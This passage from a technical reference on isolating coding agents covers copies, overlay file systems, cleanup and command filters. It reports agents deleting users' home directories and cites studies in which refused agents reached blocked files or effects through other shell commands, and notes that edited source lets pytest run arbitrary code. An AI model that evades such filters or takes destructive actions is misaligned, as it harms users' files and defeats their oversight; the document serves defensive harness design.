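- For a link that leads out of the tree, like the one in the example repository, the harness can copy the target in if the tests need it and otherwise delete the link.

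This check can't catch links that the agent creates afterwards, so the operating system also has to block writes outside the working copy. Docker's sandboxes don't follow symbolic links that lead out of the shared directory.

An ordinary copy and a reflink copy both create new files, so writing to the copy can't change the original through a hard link. `cp -l` builds a tree of hard links instead, which is fast and takes almost no space, but writing to a file in place also changes the original.

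Hard links are a greater danger when a sandbox shares the real directory with the agent. Docker warns that in this mode an agent can change a file outside the workspace if the workspace contains a hard link to it. Rules about file paths don't prevent this, because the agent is allowed to write to the path it uses. In a project whose dependencies were installed with pnpm, such a write could alter pnpm's central store and, through it, the user's other projects.

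### Absolute paths, caches and submodules

Some files contain the original's path as plain text. In Python, for example, installing a project in "editable" mode records where its source code is. After a copy, that record still holds the old path, so the tests in the working copy may import the original's code. The agent then edits a file, sees the same test fail, and has no way to fix it. The most thorough remedy is to make the copy appear inside the sandbox at the original's path, so every recorded path leads to the copy. Otherwise, the harness can search the copy for the original's path and repair or recreate the files that contain it.

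Copying the user's working directory is dangerous if it is a Git worktree, because its `.git` is a file that points to the real repository. The copied file still points there, so a commit in the copy moves the user's branch. The harness should check whether `.git` is a file or a directory, and if it is a file, make a separate clone and copy over the uncommitted edits.

Package managers and compilers keep caches in the home directory, outside any copy of the project. ai-jail mounts `.cargo` and `.cache` from the real home directory with write access, which avoids repeated downloads but lets an agent corrupt files that later builds outside the sandbox will use. On Linux, Aegis OS instead mounts the cache of downloaded Rust packages read-only and gives each agent a private directory for compiler output. Other caches can be split the same way, into a shared part that agents can only read and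 a private part for each agent to write to.

Submodules are repositories nested inside another repository. Their git data is normally in the outer repository's `.git` directory, so a copy that leaves out `.git` breaks them. A clone fetches submodules only on request, and fetching them may require network access. Git's documentation describes worktree support for submodules as incomplete and recommends against multiple checkouts of a repository that contains them. For these repositories, copying everything, including `.git`, is safer.

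### Secrets and edits during the copy

A complete copy includes secrets, so four agents would mean four more `.env` files to protect and later delete. The harness should leave out secrets by default and add a file with dummy values if the tests only need the file to exist. ai-jail can replace chosen files with empty ones inside the sandbox, and it accepts patterns such as `**/*.env`.

The original `.env` must also be inaccessible to the agent. Docker's clone mode leaves untracked files out of the clone, but the agent can still read them through the read-only mount. Docker advises users to store secrets outside the working directory or let its proxy add credentials to network requests.

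The original may also change while the harness is copying it. If the user switches branches halfway through, the copy gets some files from each branch, and the agent may spend its session on errors that exist in neither branch. A copy of `.git` made during a commit may be unusable. Reflinking with `FICLONE` captures each file at one moment, even if another program is writing to it, but the tree can still be inconsistent because its files are cloned at different moments. `clonefile` probably has the same problem when used on a directory, since Apple describes it as working as if it cloned each item individually.

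A btrfs snapshot captures the whole tree at one moment. With any other method, the harness can compare file sizes and modification times before and after copying, and start again if any have changed. If they keep changing, a development server or test watcher is probably still running, and the user has to stop it before copying.

### Cleaning up

Deleting a working copy is one of the riskiest operations in the design because it is a recursive delete close to the user's real files. Other agents have mistakenly deleted users' real files without any links being involved. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, a collision between variables caused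 the deletion.

The harness should therefore do the deleting, with fixed code, and never leave it to a script that the agent writes for the occasion. A safe order is:

1. Look up the path that the harness recorded when it made the copy. Refuse to continue if that path is not inside the directory reserved for working copies.
2. Stop every process that the agent's commands started, since a leftover process could still be writing files.
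3. Unmount anything mounted inside the copy. On Linux, `rm -rf` deletes a symbolic link without following it, but it does enter a bind mount, which makes a directory from elsewhere appear inside the tree. The `--one-file-system` option doesn't protect a bind mount that comes from the same file system.
4. Where possible, remove the copy as a unit. Unmounting a tmpfs or deleting a btrfs subvolume doesn't involve walking through the files, so there is no link to follow.
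5. Otherwise, delete the links first, including junctions on Windows, without entering them. Then delete the remaining files from a process that has no permission to write to the original.

`git worktree remove` deletes a worktree's directory and its records in the original repository's `.git`. The command fails if the worktree has uncommitted changes or untracked files, unless the caller adds `--force`. A harness should add that option only after the user has accepted or rejected the changes.

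## Layering changes over the original files

A layered working copy starts empty. The agent sees the original's files through it, and the sandbox stores only what the agent changes. Linux includes a file system for this, OverlayFS. As Brown explains in *Overlay Filesystem*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, programs should have the same access to files as in an ordinary copy, but OverlayFS copies each file only when a program needs to write to it.

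The harness sets up the overlay with one `mount` command that names four directories. The lower directory holds the original files, which OverlayFS only reads. The upper directory starts empty and collects the changes. The work directory is scratch space for OverlayFS and must be on the same file system as the upper directory. The agent works in the merged directory, which shows the lower and upper directories as a single tree. Several agents can share a lower directory, but each needs its own upper and work directories.

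### One edit, one deletion and one rename

Suppose an agent in the example repository reads `src/test_app.py`, edits `src/app.py`, deletes `src/old.py` and renames `src/util.py` to `src/helpers.py`. Each file is 80 KB.

When the agent opens `src/test_app.py`, the kernel looks for it in the upper and lower directories. Only the lower one has it, so the agent reads the original file and OverlayFS stores nothing. If both directories had a file of that name, the agent would get the upper one.

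Opening `src/app.py` for writing triggers a copy-up. OverlayFS creates `src` in the upper directory, creates `app.py` there with the same owner, permissions and modification time, and copies all 80 KB, even if the agent changes only one character. From then on, reads and writes go to the upper file.

To delete `src/old.py` without changing the original, OverlayFS puts a whiteout in the upper directory, which is a special file (a character device with the number 0/0) with the same name as the deleted file. The whiteout hides the original from programs that read the merged directory, and is itself hidden from them.

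Renaming `src/util.py` takes both steps. OverlayFS copies the file into the upper directory, moves that copy to `helpers.py`, and leaves a whiteout at the old name. The upper directory now contains a `src` directory with four entries:

| Entry in the upper directory | What it is | Size |
|---|---|---|
| `src/app.py` | full copy with the agent's edit | 80 KB |
| `src/old.py` | whiteout | none |
| `src/helpers.py` | full copy of `util.py`, contents unchanged | 80 KB |
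| `src/util.py` | whiteout | none |

When a program lists `src`, OverlayFS merges the upper and lower directories. It takes the names in the upper one, adds those that are only in the lower one, and leaves out any with a whiteout. If the agent deletes a directory and creates a new one with the same name, OverlayFS marks the new one as opaque so that the old files don't reappear in it.

By default, renaming a directory that comes from the original fails in OverlayFS with the error `EXDEV`, which normally means that the source and destination are on different file systems. The `mv` command then copies the whole directory and deletes the old one, but a program without such a fallback fails. The `redirect_dir` option makes the rename work by copying only the directory itself and recording where its contents are.

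### How large the layer gets

The four entries take up about 160 KB, while a full copy takes 480 MB. A real session also adds test caches and logs, and even `git status` can rewrite Git's index file.

Some ordinary commands make the layer much larger. `npm ci` deletes the installed dependencies and installs them again, which would put 400 MB of new files in the upper directory. `chmod -R` on the whole repository would copy all 480 MB, because changing a file's permissions also triggers a copy-up. OverlayFS's `metacopy` option delays copying a file's contents until a program writes to them, but Brown advises against it when either the upper or lower directory comes from an untrusted source.

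The underlying file system can reduce the amount of data that a copy-up duplicates. According to Dong and colleagues, OverlayFS uses reflinks on an XFS file system that supports them, so an edit duplicates only the 4 KB blocks that it overwrites. Renaming a large file on such a file system should also require little copying. On ext4, OverlayFS copies the whole file whether it is edited or renamed.

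### Putting the upper directory in memory

If their upper directories were in a tmpfs, the four agents from the previous section would need 8 MB of memory for their edits, compared with 1.92 GB for full copies. The agents read unchanged files from the same lower directory, so the kernel can cache one copy of each file for all of them.

The saving disappears if all four agents run `npm ci`, which would put 1.6 GB of dependencies in memory, so each tmpfs still needs a size limit. The limit must leave room for the largest file an agent might edit, because copy-up copies the whole file. The work directory must be in the same tmpfs as the upper directory.

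When the harness saves the upper directory before unmounting the tmpfs, it should preserve whiteouts and extended attributes (labels that a file system stores with a file), because OverlayFS uses both to record changes. If the copy drops the whiteouts, the deleted files will reappear.

OverlayFS's `volatile` option keeps the layer on disk but avoids waiting for the disk by ignoring requests to confirm that data has been written. After a crash, OverlayFS will not mount that layer again until someone removes a marker directory. Brown recommends the option only for data that is easy to recreate.

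### When the original changes

A full copy is independent of the original once it is complete, but an overlay keeps reading the original throughout the session. Brown says changes to the lower directory are not allowed while the overlay is mounted. If they happen anyway, the kernel won't crash or deadlock, but the overlay's behavior is undefined.

A user may well break this rule by continuing to edit the repository while the agent works. The agent would probably see the user's new version of any file it has not changed, and its own version of any file it has. If the user switches branches, the agent could see a mix of files from both. The same can happen during a full copy, but with an overlay the risk lasts for the whole session.

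The remedy is to give the overlay a lower directory that nobody edits, such as a btrfs snapshot or a reflink copy. Four agents can share one frozen copy, each writing to its own upper directory. On ext4, the frozen copy would take up 480 MB, no matter how many agents share it. Without one, the user has to avoid editing the original until the agent finishes.

If the user stops a session and unmounts the overlay, pulls new commits into the original, and then remounts, the result is defined only if the session has not used `redirect_dir`, `metacopy` or two other optional features. A harness that enables `redirect_dir` to speed up directory renames should therefore not reuse an upper directory after the original has changed.

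### Paths, links and secrets

Inside the sandbox, a layer can appear at the same path as the original files, so that absolute paths in the project's files lead to the layer. AgentFS does this on Linux by mounting its overlay onto the current working directory inside a mount namespace, which gives a group of processes its own view of the mounted file systems.

Hard links are less dangerous here than when the agent works directly on the original files, because copy-up creates a separate file. By default, OverlayFS also breaks the link between two hard-linked names in the working copy, which could confuse a program that expects both names to have the same contents.

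A symbolic link that leads out of the repository is as dangerous in an overlay mounted only on the repository as in a full copy. YoloFS avoids the problem by covering the whole file system, so it also captures writes to the link's target.

An agent can still read secrets through a layer, because unchanged files come from the original repository. The harness can hide `.env` by putting a file with the same name and dummy values in the upper directory before mounting the overlay. It must then leave that file out of the write-back, or the dummy values will replace the user's real ones.

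### User-space layers

OverlayFS runs inside the kernel, and mounting it normally requires root privileges. Brown describes a `userxattr` option that helps users mount it without root, but the system must also let ordinary users create the necessary namespaces.

FUSE (Filesystem in Userspace) lets an ordinary program implement a file system. When a process opens or reads a file, the kernel forwards the request to that program and returns the result to the process. This extra step makes file access slower, but developers can change how the layer stores its data without modifying the kernel.

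AgentFS keeps its layer in SQLite, a database stored in a single file. One table holds the names, sizes and whiteout markers, and another holds the files' contents in blocks. A database query can list every deletion, and copying one file backs up the session's changes. Turso describes a rename as deleting the old file and creating a new one, so renaming a large original file should require copying the whole file, as with OverlayFS on ext4. On macOS, AgentFS mounts the layer through a local server for NFS, a network file protocol that macOS supports, because FUSE would require a third-party kernel extension. Turso still labels AgentFS as beta software and advises users to keep backups.

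*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents BranchFS, which also uses FUSE but stores changed files in an ordinary directory. It needs no root privileges. Like OverlayFS, it copies a whole file at the first write and marks deletions with small placeholder files. It does not support named pipes, sockets or device files in the layer, so a test suite that creates a socket inside the repository might fail.

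### Intercepting system calls

By default, Sandlock intercepts system calls instead of mounting a file system. The kernel pauses the agent's process at certain calls and notifies Sandlock's supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. If the agent opens `src/app.py` for writing, the supervisor redirects the call to a copy in an upper directory. It also handles deletions, renames and new directories, and merges names from the upper and lower layers when a program lists a directory. An emulated shell, which uses its own versions of common commands, can keep a similar layer in memory.

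This method needs neither root privileges nor a mount namespace. It adds time to each intercepted call, but Wang and Zheng's list of calls that Sandlock intercepts does not include ordinary reads and writes to an already open file. A program that reads one large file should therefore run at nearly full speed, while a build that opens thousands of small files would slow down more.

The Sandlock paper doesn't report how long it takes to open a file this way. In its network test, where the supervisor handles each message, a round trip took 55 microseconds instead of 20. If opening a file also took an extra 35 microseconds, opening all 20,000 dependency files in the example repository would take about 0.7 seconds longer. Sandlock can instead use BranchFS, which keeps the supervisor out of each file operation and can limit the size of the layer.

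### Renaming without copying

In OverlayFS, the upper directory mirrors the paths the agent sees, so a renamed file's contents must be stored at its new path. Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS to store contents and paths separately.

YoloFS keeps the contents of new and changed files in a flat store, a single directory of numbered files. An override tree in the kernel's memory maps each changed path to a file in the store, to a path in the original, or to nothing if the agent has deleted it. A rename changes only this tree. The first write to an original file still copies the whole file, unless the program empties it first. YoloFS also records each change in a journal, which it later uses to list the changes for the user.

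The six calls described at the start of this reference, in which a directory `a` holds the files `x`, `y` and `z`, change the tree as follows:

| System call | Change to the override tree |
|---|---|
| Open `a/x` and empty it | `a/x` leads to stored file 1, which is empty |
| Write new text to `a/x` | None, because the text goes into stored file 1 |
| Delete `a/y` | `a/y` leads to nothing |
| Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | `a/y` leads to stored file 1, and `a/x` to nothing |
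| Create the directory `c` | `c` leads to stored item 2, an empty directory |
| Rename `a` to `c/b` | `c/b` leads to the original `a` and takes over the entries for `x` and `y`, while `a` leads to nothing |

If the agent now opens `c/b/z`, YoloFS opens the original `a/z`, because `c/b` stands for the original directory `a` and `z` has no entry of its own. The path `c/b/y` leads to stored file 1, and `c/b/x` does not exist. YoloFS hasn't copied any of the original's contents.

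With OverlayFS's default settings, the last call would fail with `EXDEV`, and `mv` would then copy `z` into the upper directory. If `z` were a directory holding a 5 GB dataset on ext4, renaming it would copy 5 GB. `redirect_dir` would avoid this copy, but it doesn't help when the agent renames a single file.

The drawback of YoloFS is that an administrator would have to install its kernel file system. It supports Linux 6.8 and 7.0, the default kernels of two Ubuntu releases. Copying an 80 KB source file on rename adds almost no overhead, so YoloFS's design matters most for repositories with large data files or for agents that move whole directories.

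### What file access costs

Zhong and colleagues compared YoloFS, OverlayFS and BranchFS with plain ext4 on a server with a SATA solid-state disk. One thread read or wrote a 1 GB file that was already in the layer, 4 KB at a time, so the results exclude the overhead of the first copy.

| Test | ext4 | YoloFS | OverlayFS | BranchFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential read from disk | 0.5 GB/s | 0% | +1% | −3% |
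| Sequential read from memory | 2.5 GB/s | +1% | −23% | −62% |
| Sequential write | 0.9 GB/s | −2% | −15% | −85% |
| Random read from disk | 0.03 GB/s | −2% | 0% | −17% |
| Random read from memory | 2.3 GB/s | 0% | −19% | −93% |
| Random write | 0.8 GB/s | −1% | −12% | −84% |

Ext4's own speed varied by 1% to 6%, so YoloFS shows no clear slowdown in any of these tests. When data comes from disk, the disk is usually slow enough to hide a layer's overhead. The overhead shows when the data is already in memory, which is common in a repository whose tests run repeatedly. In these tests, OverlayFS was 12% to 23% slower than ext4 for writes and for reads from memory. This is worse than its documentation suggests, as Brown writes that OverlayFS is barely involved in further operations on a file after a copy-up.

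For a more realistic test, the researchers adapted a series of real Linux kernel patches. The workload created a git worktree and built the kernel. For each patch, it then searched and read the relevant files, edited them, rebuilt the kernel and made a git commit. YoloFS took as long as ext4, apart from an extra 3.5 seconds at the end to write more than 100,000 files back to the original. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS, partly because it had to remount the overlay to save a snapshot after each step. A single overlay kept mounted for the whole session would probably be faster.

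BranchFS added more than two minutes to an initial build that otherwise took 20 seconds, and a bug then stopped it from continuing. Wang and Zheng give a more favorable picture of their own file system. On a 50 MB file, they measured these sequential speeds:

| Setup | Read | Write |
|---|---|---|
| Native file system | 8,800 MB/s | 576 MB/s |
| BranchFS through plain FUSE | 1,655 MB/s | 631 MB/s |
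| BranchFS with passthrough | 7,236 MB/s | 719 MB/s |

Plain FUSE gave 19% of native read speed. Passthrough, which lets the kernel read unmodified files without involving the BranchFS program, raised this to 82%.

The two sets of results for plain sequential reads don't conflict. In Zhong and colleagues' test with data in memory, BranchFS kept 38% of ext4's speed. It kept a smaller share in its developers' own test, but the comparison file system was much faster there than in Zhong and colleagues' test, partly because the developers used 64 KB blocks. Passthrough would not have helped in Zhong and colleagues' test, because it applies only to unmodified files and their file was already in the layer.

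The write results differ because the tests measured different things. BranchFS ignores a program's request to confirm that its data has reached the disk, while the native file system in Wang and Zheng's test had to wait for that confirmation. In Zhong and colleagues' test, ext4 wrote at 0.9 GB/s, which is faster than a SATA disk can accept data, so most of the writes were probably still in memory. BranchFS had no wait to avoid there, so the time added by the extra trips through FUSE showed in the results.

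Wang and Zheng argue that their speeds are good enough because an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model, which takes 0.1 to 10 seconds to respond. This is reasonable for an agent that reads and edits a few files, but not for large builds, which involve many small file operations. A two-minute delay is much longer than a model response. Both groups tested their own file systems, so a team choosing between them should time its own build and test suite on each.

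### Earlier systems

Researchers were running programs over disposable layers before coding agents existed. *Application-Level Isolation and Recovery with Solitude* (Jain, Shafique and colleagues, 2008) describes running untrusted programs, such as web browsers, over a copy-on-write file system built with FUSE. The user could discard the changes or commit them, a step inspired by Sun's *One Way Isolation*. Solitude also kept hard-linked names together inside the layer, but the bookkeeping added a lot of overhead when a program unpacked a large source archive. *Operating System Transactions* (Porter, Hofmann and colleagues, 2009) describes TxOS, a modified Linux kernel that let a program group system calls so that all of their changes took effect together or not at all. Installing OpenSSH this way added 10% overhead. However, each group's changes had to fit in memory, and a program could deadlock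 if it waited for a reply from outside the group, which would rule out many of the commands that agents run. Mbox, the 2013 MIT CSAIL tool mentioned earlier, intercepted system calls as Sandlock does, but through an older debugging interface. At the end, it offered the user a menu for inspecting the changes and committing some or all of them. *Practical and Effective Sandboxing for Non-root Users* (Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) reports that Mbox's CPU overhead ranged from 0.1% to 45.2%, depending on the workload. That range is another reason to test Sandlock's default method on a real build before adopting it.

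### Choosing between a layer and a full copy

A layer's main advantage is that the time to create it doesn't depend on the size of the repository. BranchFS took about 0.3 milliseconds to create a layer over 100, 1,000 or 10,000 files. At the rate *Aegis OS* reports for APFS, cloning a million files would take more than six seconds. The user would hardly notice the difference for the example repository, though.

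Disk space is a stronger reason to use a layer on ext4 than on filesystems that support reflinks. Four full copies of a 10 GB repository take up 40 GB, while four overlays need extra space only for what the agents change. On btrfs, XFS or APFS, a reflink copy saves most of that space too. The copy also stays the same when the user edits the original, and it adds no layer to each file operation. It is usually the better choice unless the repository has a very large number of files.

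A full copy is simpler for a small repository on any file system. It is also better when the agent will rewrite most of the files, because a layer would be nearly as large as a copy and still slow down file access.

A full copy or a reflink copy needs no special privileges. OverlayFS needs either root or a system that allows unprivileged mounts. BranchFS and Sandlock work without root, but Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later. On macOS, an APFS clone avoids the NFS server that AgentFS needs. None of these layers runs directly on Windows, so a harness there needs a full copy or a Linux virtual machine.

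## Restricting the commands an agent may run

A copy or a layer keeps the agent's changes out of the original, but it doesn't limit which programs the agent can start. A harness can limit them by comparing each command with a list of patterns, starting a fixed set of programs without a shell, or replacing the shell with an imitation that runs inside the harness.

### Matching the command text

A pattern filter compares the text of the model's command with a list of rules. Each rule pairs a pattern with a decision, usually to run the command, ask the user or refuse. Zhong and colleagues counted the default rules in six harnesses:

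| Harness | Default rules | Lines of code | Patterns that users can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | about 150 | closed source | wildcards |
| VS Code Copilot | 122 | 5,600 | regular expressions |
| Codex CLI | 120 | 4,700 | command prefixes |
| Gemini CLI | 75 | 1,500 | regular expressions |
| OpenCode | 10 | 800 | wildcards |
| Cursor | none | none | wildcards, for allowing only |

Much of that code probably works out which programs a command will start. A shell command can join several commands, insert the output of one into another, expand variables and wildcards, and redirect output into a file. Claude Code therefore splits `git status && npm test` into two parts and runs the full command without asking the user only if it would allow both parts. According to Anthropic, it also checks the command that a wrapper such as `timeout` runs, and asks the user about any command that it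 can't parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters.

In Claude Code, the pattern `ls *` matches `ls src`, but without the space, `ls*` also matches `lsof`, a different program. Rules that refuse commands override rules that allow them, so allowing one `aws` command has no effect if another rule refuses them all. Although `find` normally only reads files, Claude Code asks before running it with an unquoted wildcard, because the shell could expand the wildcard into an option that deletes files.

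Codex matches rules against a command's list of words instead of its raw text. OpenAI's *Rules* gives the example of the pattern `gh pr view`, which matches `gh pr view 7888` but misses the same request with an option placed before `view`. Codex splits a script into separate commands only if the script consists of plain words and simple operators. If the script contains a redirect, variable, wildcard or loop, Codex treats it as a single call to the shell, which an ordinary allow rule won't match. Rule authors can attach examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks them when it loads the rules. This feature would be useful in other harnesses, since a rule that never matches is otherwise easy to overlook.

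The same decision can have different effects in different harnesses. In Codex, a command that matches an "allow" rule runs outside the sandbox. In VS Code, setting a command to `false` makes the editor ask the user for approval rather than block the command. According to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, Copilot sessions may approve read-only or sandboxed commands before checking these rules. A team that copies its rules from one harness to another could end up with much weaker protection.

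Lists of allowed commands also grow as users answer prompts. Zhong and colleagues show a Codex session in which the user asked to replace one word in one file. The prompt included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, which can edit any file the user can write to. Claude Code saves such approvals in the repository's settings, and if the session runs in a git worktree, it saves them in the main checkout. A user may therefore approve a command because the worktree's files are disposable, and the approval will also apply to later sessions in the real repository. A harness with a copy-on-write sandbox should keep a separate list for sandboxed sessions and store it outside the working copy, where the agent can't edit it.

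### Running programs without a shell

A harness can avoid interpreting shell syntax by not using a shell. Batchelder, in *Shell = Maybe*, explains the choice for Python's `subprocess` module, which can either pass a string to a shell or start a program directly with a list of arguments. The difference shows with a file named `notes; old.txt`:

| Python call | What happens |
|---|---|
| `run("cat notes; old.txt", shell=True)` | The shell treats the semicolon as the end of a command. It runs `cat notes` and then tries to run a program named `old.txt` |
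| `run(["cat", "notes; old.txt"])` | The kernel starts `cat` with one argument, and `cat` prints the file |

According to Python's documentation, which aldwinaldwin (2019) quotes on the language's bug tracker, any character can safely go into an argument list. But a caller that uses a shell has to quote special characters correctly.

With this design, the model supplies a program name and its arguments separately. The harness looks up the name in a fixed table and starts the program by its full path. If the harness used the bare name, the system would search a list of directories for it and could run a file from the working copy instead. A post on Python's tutor mailing list, *subprocess module*, demonstrates this with a script named `ls -l`. Once the current directory is on the search path, asking Python to run the string `ls -l` without a shell starts that script.

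The harness then has to check the arguments, because an option can make a program that reads files, such as `find` or `git`, change them or run other programs. Accepting only a short list of known options is safer than rejecting a list of dangerous ones. For each file argument, the harness should follow any links and refuse a path that ends outside the working copy. In the example repository, this would stop `cat` from reading through the symbolic link to the outside directory. Another process could still change a link after the check but before the program opens the file, so the operating system has to enforce the same limit.

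Without a shell, commands can't use pipes, wildcards, redirects or variables, all of which models use routinely. *FailureMem* (2026) describes a system for repairing software bugs that still permits pipes. Its agent explores the repository with read-only commands, each of which runs as a separate process in the repository's top directory. When a command contains a pipe, the harness checks that the program receiving the data can't write files. It blocks `cd`, since a change of directory would not carry over to the next command. It also stops commands that run too long, and searches skip directories such as `.git` and `node_modules`. According to the paper, these commands are enough for the agent to find related files and follow imports while it prepares a patch.

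### Imitating the shell

An emulated shell goes further and starts no real programs. Socket's *just-bash* documents a TypeScript library of the same name, which has about 704,000 downloads a week. It parses bash scripts and has its own versions of common tools such as `grep`, `sed`, `awk` and `tar`. When an agent runs `rm`, a TypeScript function inside the harness's process removes the file. `curl` doesn't exist unless the developer configures network access, and Python and JavaScript are off by default.

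just-bash includes a copy-on-write layer called OverlayFs. The developer gives it the path of a real directory. `cat package.json` then reads the file from disk, while `echo "modified" > package.json` stores a new version in memory. Later commands read the new version, although the shell's variables and current directory reset after each call. The original never changes, and the new version disappears when the session ends. This takes neither root privileges nor a mount. As with other layers, the agent can still print `.env`.

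tinysandbox, a similar library written in Rust, is smaller. It has 25 built-in commands and doesn't support wildcards, subshells or inserting one command's output into another. An unsupported feature produces an error message, which gives the agent a chance to rewrite the command. By default, all files are in memory. The developer can attach a real directory instead, but writes then go straight to disk, so the harness would have to attach a working copy to protect the original. tinysandbox never follows symbolic links in an attached directory, so the link in the example repository would lead nowhere.

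The two libraries also read large files differently, which matters for repositories that contain datasets. According to tinysandbox's documentation, just-bash loads a whole file into memory to read any part of it, while tinysandbox reads in small pieces, so it can print the first line of a huge log without loading the rest.

Neither library can run a compiler, a package manager or any other ordinary program from the disk. just-bash's optional Python runs in WebAssembly, a format for programs that can use only what their host provides. It can handle small scripts, but a Python package with code compiled for Linux or macOS won't load. JavaScript in tinysandbox can't import npm packages. Test suites usually depend on such packages, so the example repository's tests would almost certainly fail to start. just-bash also has no `git` command. Socket's page recommends a full virtual machine for running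 arbitrary programs.

Developers can add their own commands to both libraries, including one that starts the real test suite. The test suite would run outside the emulated shell and need its own confinement. With OverlayFs, the agent's edits exist only in the harness's memory, so the test suite would test the unedited files on disk unless the harness first wrote the changed files into a working copy.

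An emulated shell therefore suits tasks that involve reading and searching. Vercel's *In-Memory Implementation*, part of a course on building agents, recommends just-bash for exploring code. An environment variable switches the course's harness between just-bash and a real shell.

Running the emulated shell inside the harness also creates a risk, because a bug in the shell could give a script the harness's own access to the machine. just-bash is beta software, and its documentation lists the lack of a virtual machine as a risk. tinysandbox's developers recommend adding protection from the operating system for hostile workloads. The *Threat Model* for gbash, another emulated shell, labels it alpha software and gives similar advice for sensitive data. The *Threat Model* for Bashkit, a fourth, lists threats that include scripts exhausting resources, escaping the sandbox or exposing information.

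### Why command names don't limit effects

The developers of an emulated shell write every command in it, so they can decide what each one can do. A list of real programs gives much less control. Many programs can produce the same effect, so a filter that prevents deletion by matching text would have to recognize `rm`, `unlink`, certain options of `find`, and the delete function of every programming language on the machine. One program can also produce many effects. `git branch` lists branches, but with another option it deletes them.

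Interpreters and build tools are the extreme case because their effects depend on files that the filter doesn't read, as with `python3 setup.py` and `make` earlier.

Both problems are common in the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. In 77 of them, the harness restricted its built-in file tools, but the agent reached the same files through the shell. In 52, a filter on shell commands failed because it checked the command's text and not its effect. A report can fall into both groups. Like the study's other counts, these numbers don't measure how often filters fail, but they show that the failures happen in ordinary use, often because an agent that is refused looks for another way to finish its task.

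Claude Code now closes part of this gap. A user's rule against reading a file also applies to redirects and to shell commands that Claude Code recognizes, such as `cat`. It doesn't apply to a recursive search that doesn't name the file or to a script that opens the file. Anthropic describes rules that try to restrict a command's arguments as "fragile". VS Code's documentation calls automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Slides from a course at UT Austin make the same distinction, describing text patterns as guardrails against accidents.

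Adding more rules won't solve this. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (Su and Wen, 2026) describes training agents to work in a shell with a filter that rejects only recursive deletion and fork bombs, which are programs that start copies of themselves until the machine stalls. The filter blocks these commands because they could do damage even inside the directory where the agent may write, while kernel limits enforce the other restrictions. In a copy-on-write sandbox, the user can recover from a recursive deletion by discarding the copy, so blocking one there mainly saves time.

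### What an allowlist is good for

An allowlist can still prevent many accidents. In the 290 reports, mistakes by the model were far more common than prompt injection. A command that deletes the wrong directory by mistake is not deliberately disguised, so a short list of refusals catches the usual forms. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* refuses `rm -rf`, `git reset --hard` and recursive permission changes, among others. It also runs 13 read-only commands without a prompt, which leaves the user more attention for the other commands.

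The refusal message should explain what the agent may do instead. Otherwise, the agent might try a different command with the same effect. Codex lets a rule include a reason and recommends naming an alternative, such as `rg` instead of `grep`.

Restricting commands also makes logs clearer. An argument list records the program the harness started and its arguments, so a reviewer can search the log for every call to `git`. just-bash can return the names of all the commands in a script and save the output of each one. These logs are less informative about interpreters, because an entry for `python3` doesn't show what the script did.

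For read-only tasks, an allowlist can effectively limit what an agent's commands do. Suppose a user asks the agent to explain how the example project handles logins. The agent needs to list, search and read files, so the harness can provide three programs for that, check their options, and leave out every interpreter, build tool and editing tool. The agent then has no ordinary way to change anything, because no program on the list can write files or run other code. It can still read secrets unless the harness also restricts paths.

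### Using commands as a trigger

A harness can also tighten other limits when a particular program starts. Sandlock supports this with `policy_fn`, a function the harness's developer writes in Python or Rust. When the confined process tries to start a program, open a file or make a network connection, the kernel pauses it and Sandlock's supervisor calls the function. The function receives the type of system call and the process ID, plus the argument list if the call starts a program. It can allow the call, refuse it, or allow it and flag it for later review. It can also tighten the sandbox's limits for the rest of the run.

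In Wang and Zheng's sample code, a function checks the arguments for `curl` each time a program starts. If it finds `curl`, it only flags the call and lets it run. Otherwise, it cuts off network access and blocks a sensitive system file. Wang and Zheng describe the match as a signal, not a containment boundary, because a renamed tool would escape it. The kernel and the supervisor, however, enforce the network limit whatever the program is called.

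This is useful when one script installs packages and then runs tests. `npm install` needs the network but the tests often don't, so the function can cut off the network when the test runner starts. It may fail to detect the test runner if the script starts it in an unexpected way, which would leave the network open. The initial limits therefore have to be acceptable for the whole run. If the agent installs packages and runs tests in separate tool calls, the harness can give each call its own limits and doesn't have to detect when the tests start.

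A supervisor can't safely approve a command just by reading its arguments, because they are in the program's memory and the kernel reads them again after the approval. Another thread could change them in between, and the kernel would then run a command the supervisor hadn't approved. Sandlock prevents this by freezing every process and thread that could change that memory before it reads the arguments, and it refuses the call if it can't freeze them. It doesn't pass file paths to the function and relies on fixed kernel rules for those instead.

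This protection slows process creation. In Wang and Zheng's test, Sandlock created about 1,900 processes a second, and about 30% more with `policy_fn` turned off. The protection therefore adds roughly 0.12 milliseconds per process, or 0.6 seconds for a build that starts 5,000 of them.

### Commands for the failing test

The agent needs only a few commands for the failing test in the example repository. The table compares these commands under the default lists in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, under a fixed set of programs without a shell, and under just-bash.

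| Step | Command | Default pattern lists | Fixed programs | just-bash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | `pytest` | on neither list | runs if the designer includes it | can't run the real suite |
| Find the code | `rg` | runs without a prompt | runs with checked options | runs |
| Read the code | `cat`, `head` | run without a prompt | run on paths in the working copy | run |
| Edit the code | `sed` or a file tool | `sed` is on neither list | best left to the file tool | `sed` works, but changes stay in memory |
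| Compare versions | `git diff` | runs without a prompt | runs with checked options | no `git`, only `diff` |

Apart from editing and testing, the agent can do everything with a short list of programs that mostly read files. But it has to be able to run `pytest` to tell whether its fix works.

`pytest` runs the project's test files as Python code, and those files import the source files they test. Since the agent is supposed to edit the source files, it can put any code it likes into `src/app.py` and have `pytest` run it, using only actions that the harness allows. Leaving `python` off the list of allowed commands doesn't prevent this. Neither does allowing only fixed arguments to `pytest`, which just stops the agent from adding options. Making the test files read-only would stop the agent from weakening the tests, but they would still import the edited source.

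The risk exists even if the agent behaves well, because the tests also import code from the 20,000 installed dependency files, and a hostile package among them would run with the same access. `npm test`, `make` and `cargo test` all carry this risk.

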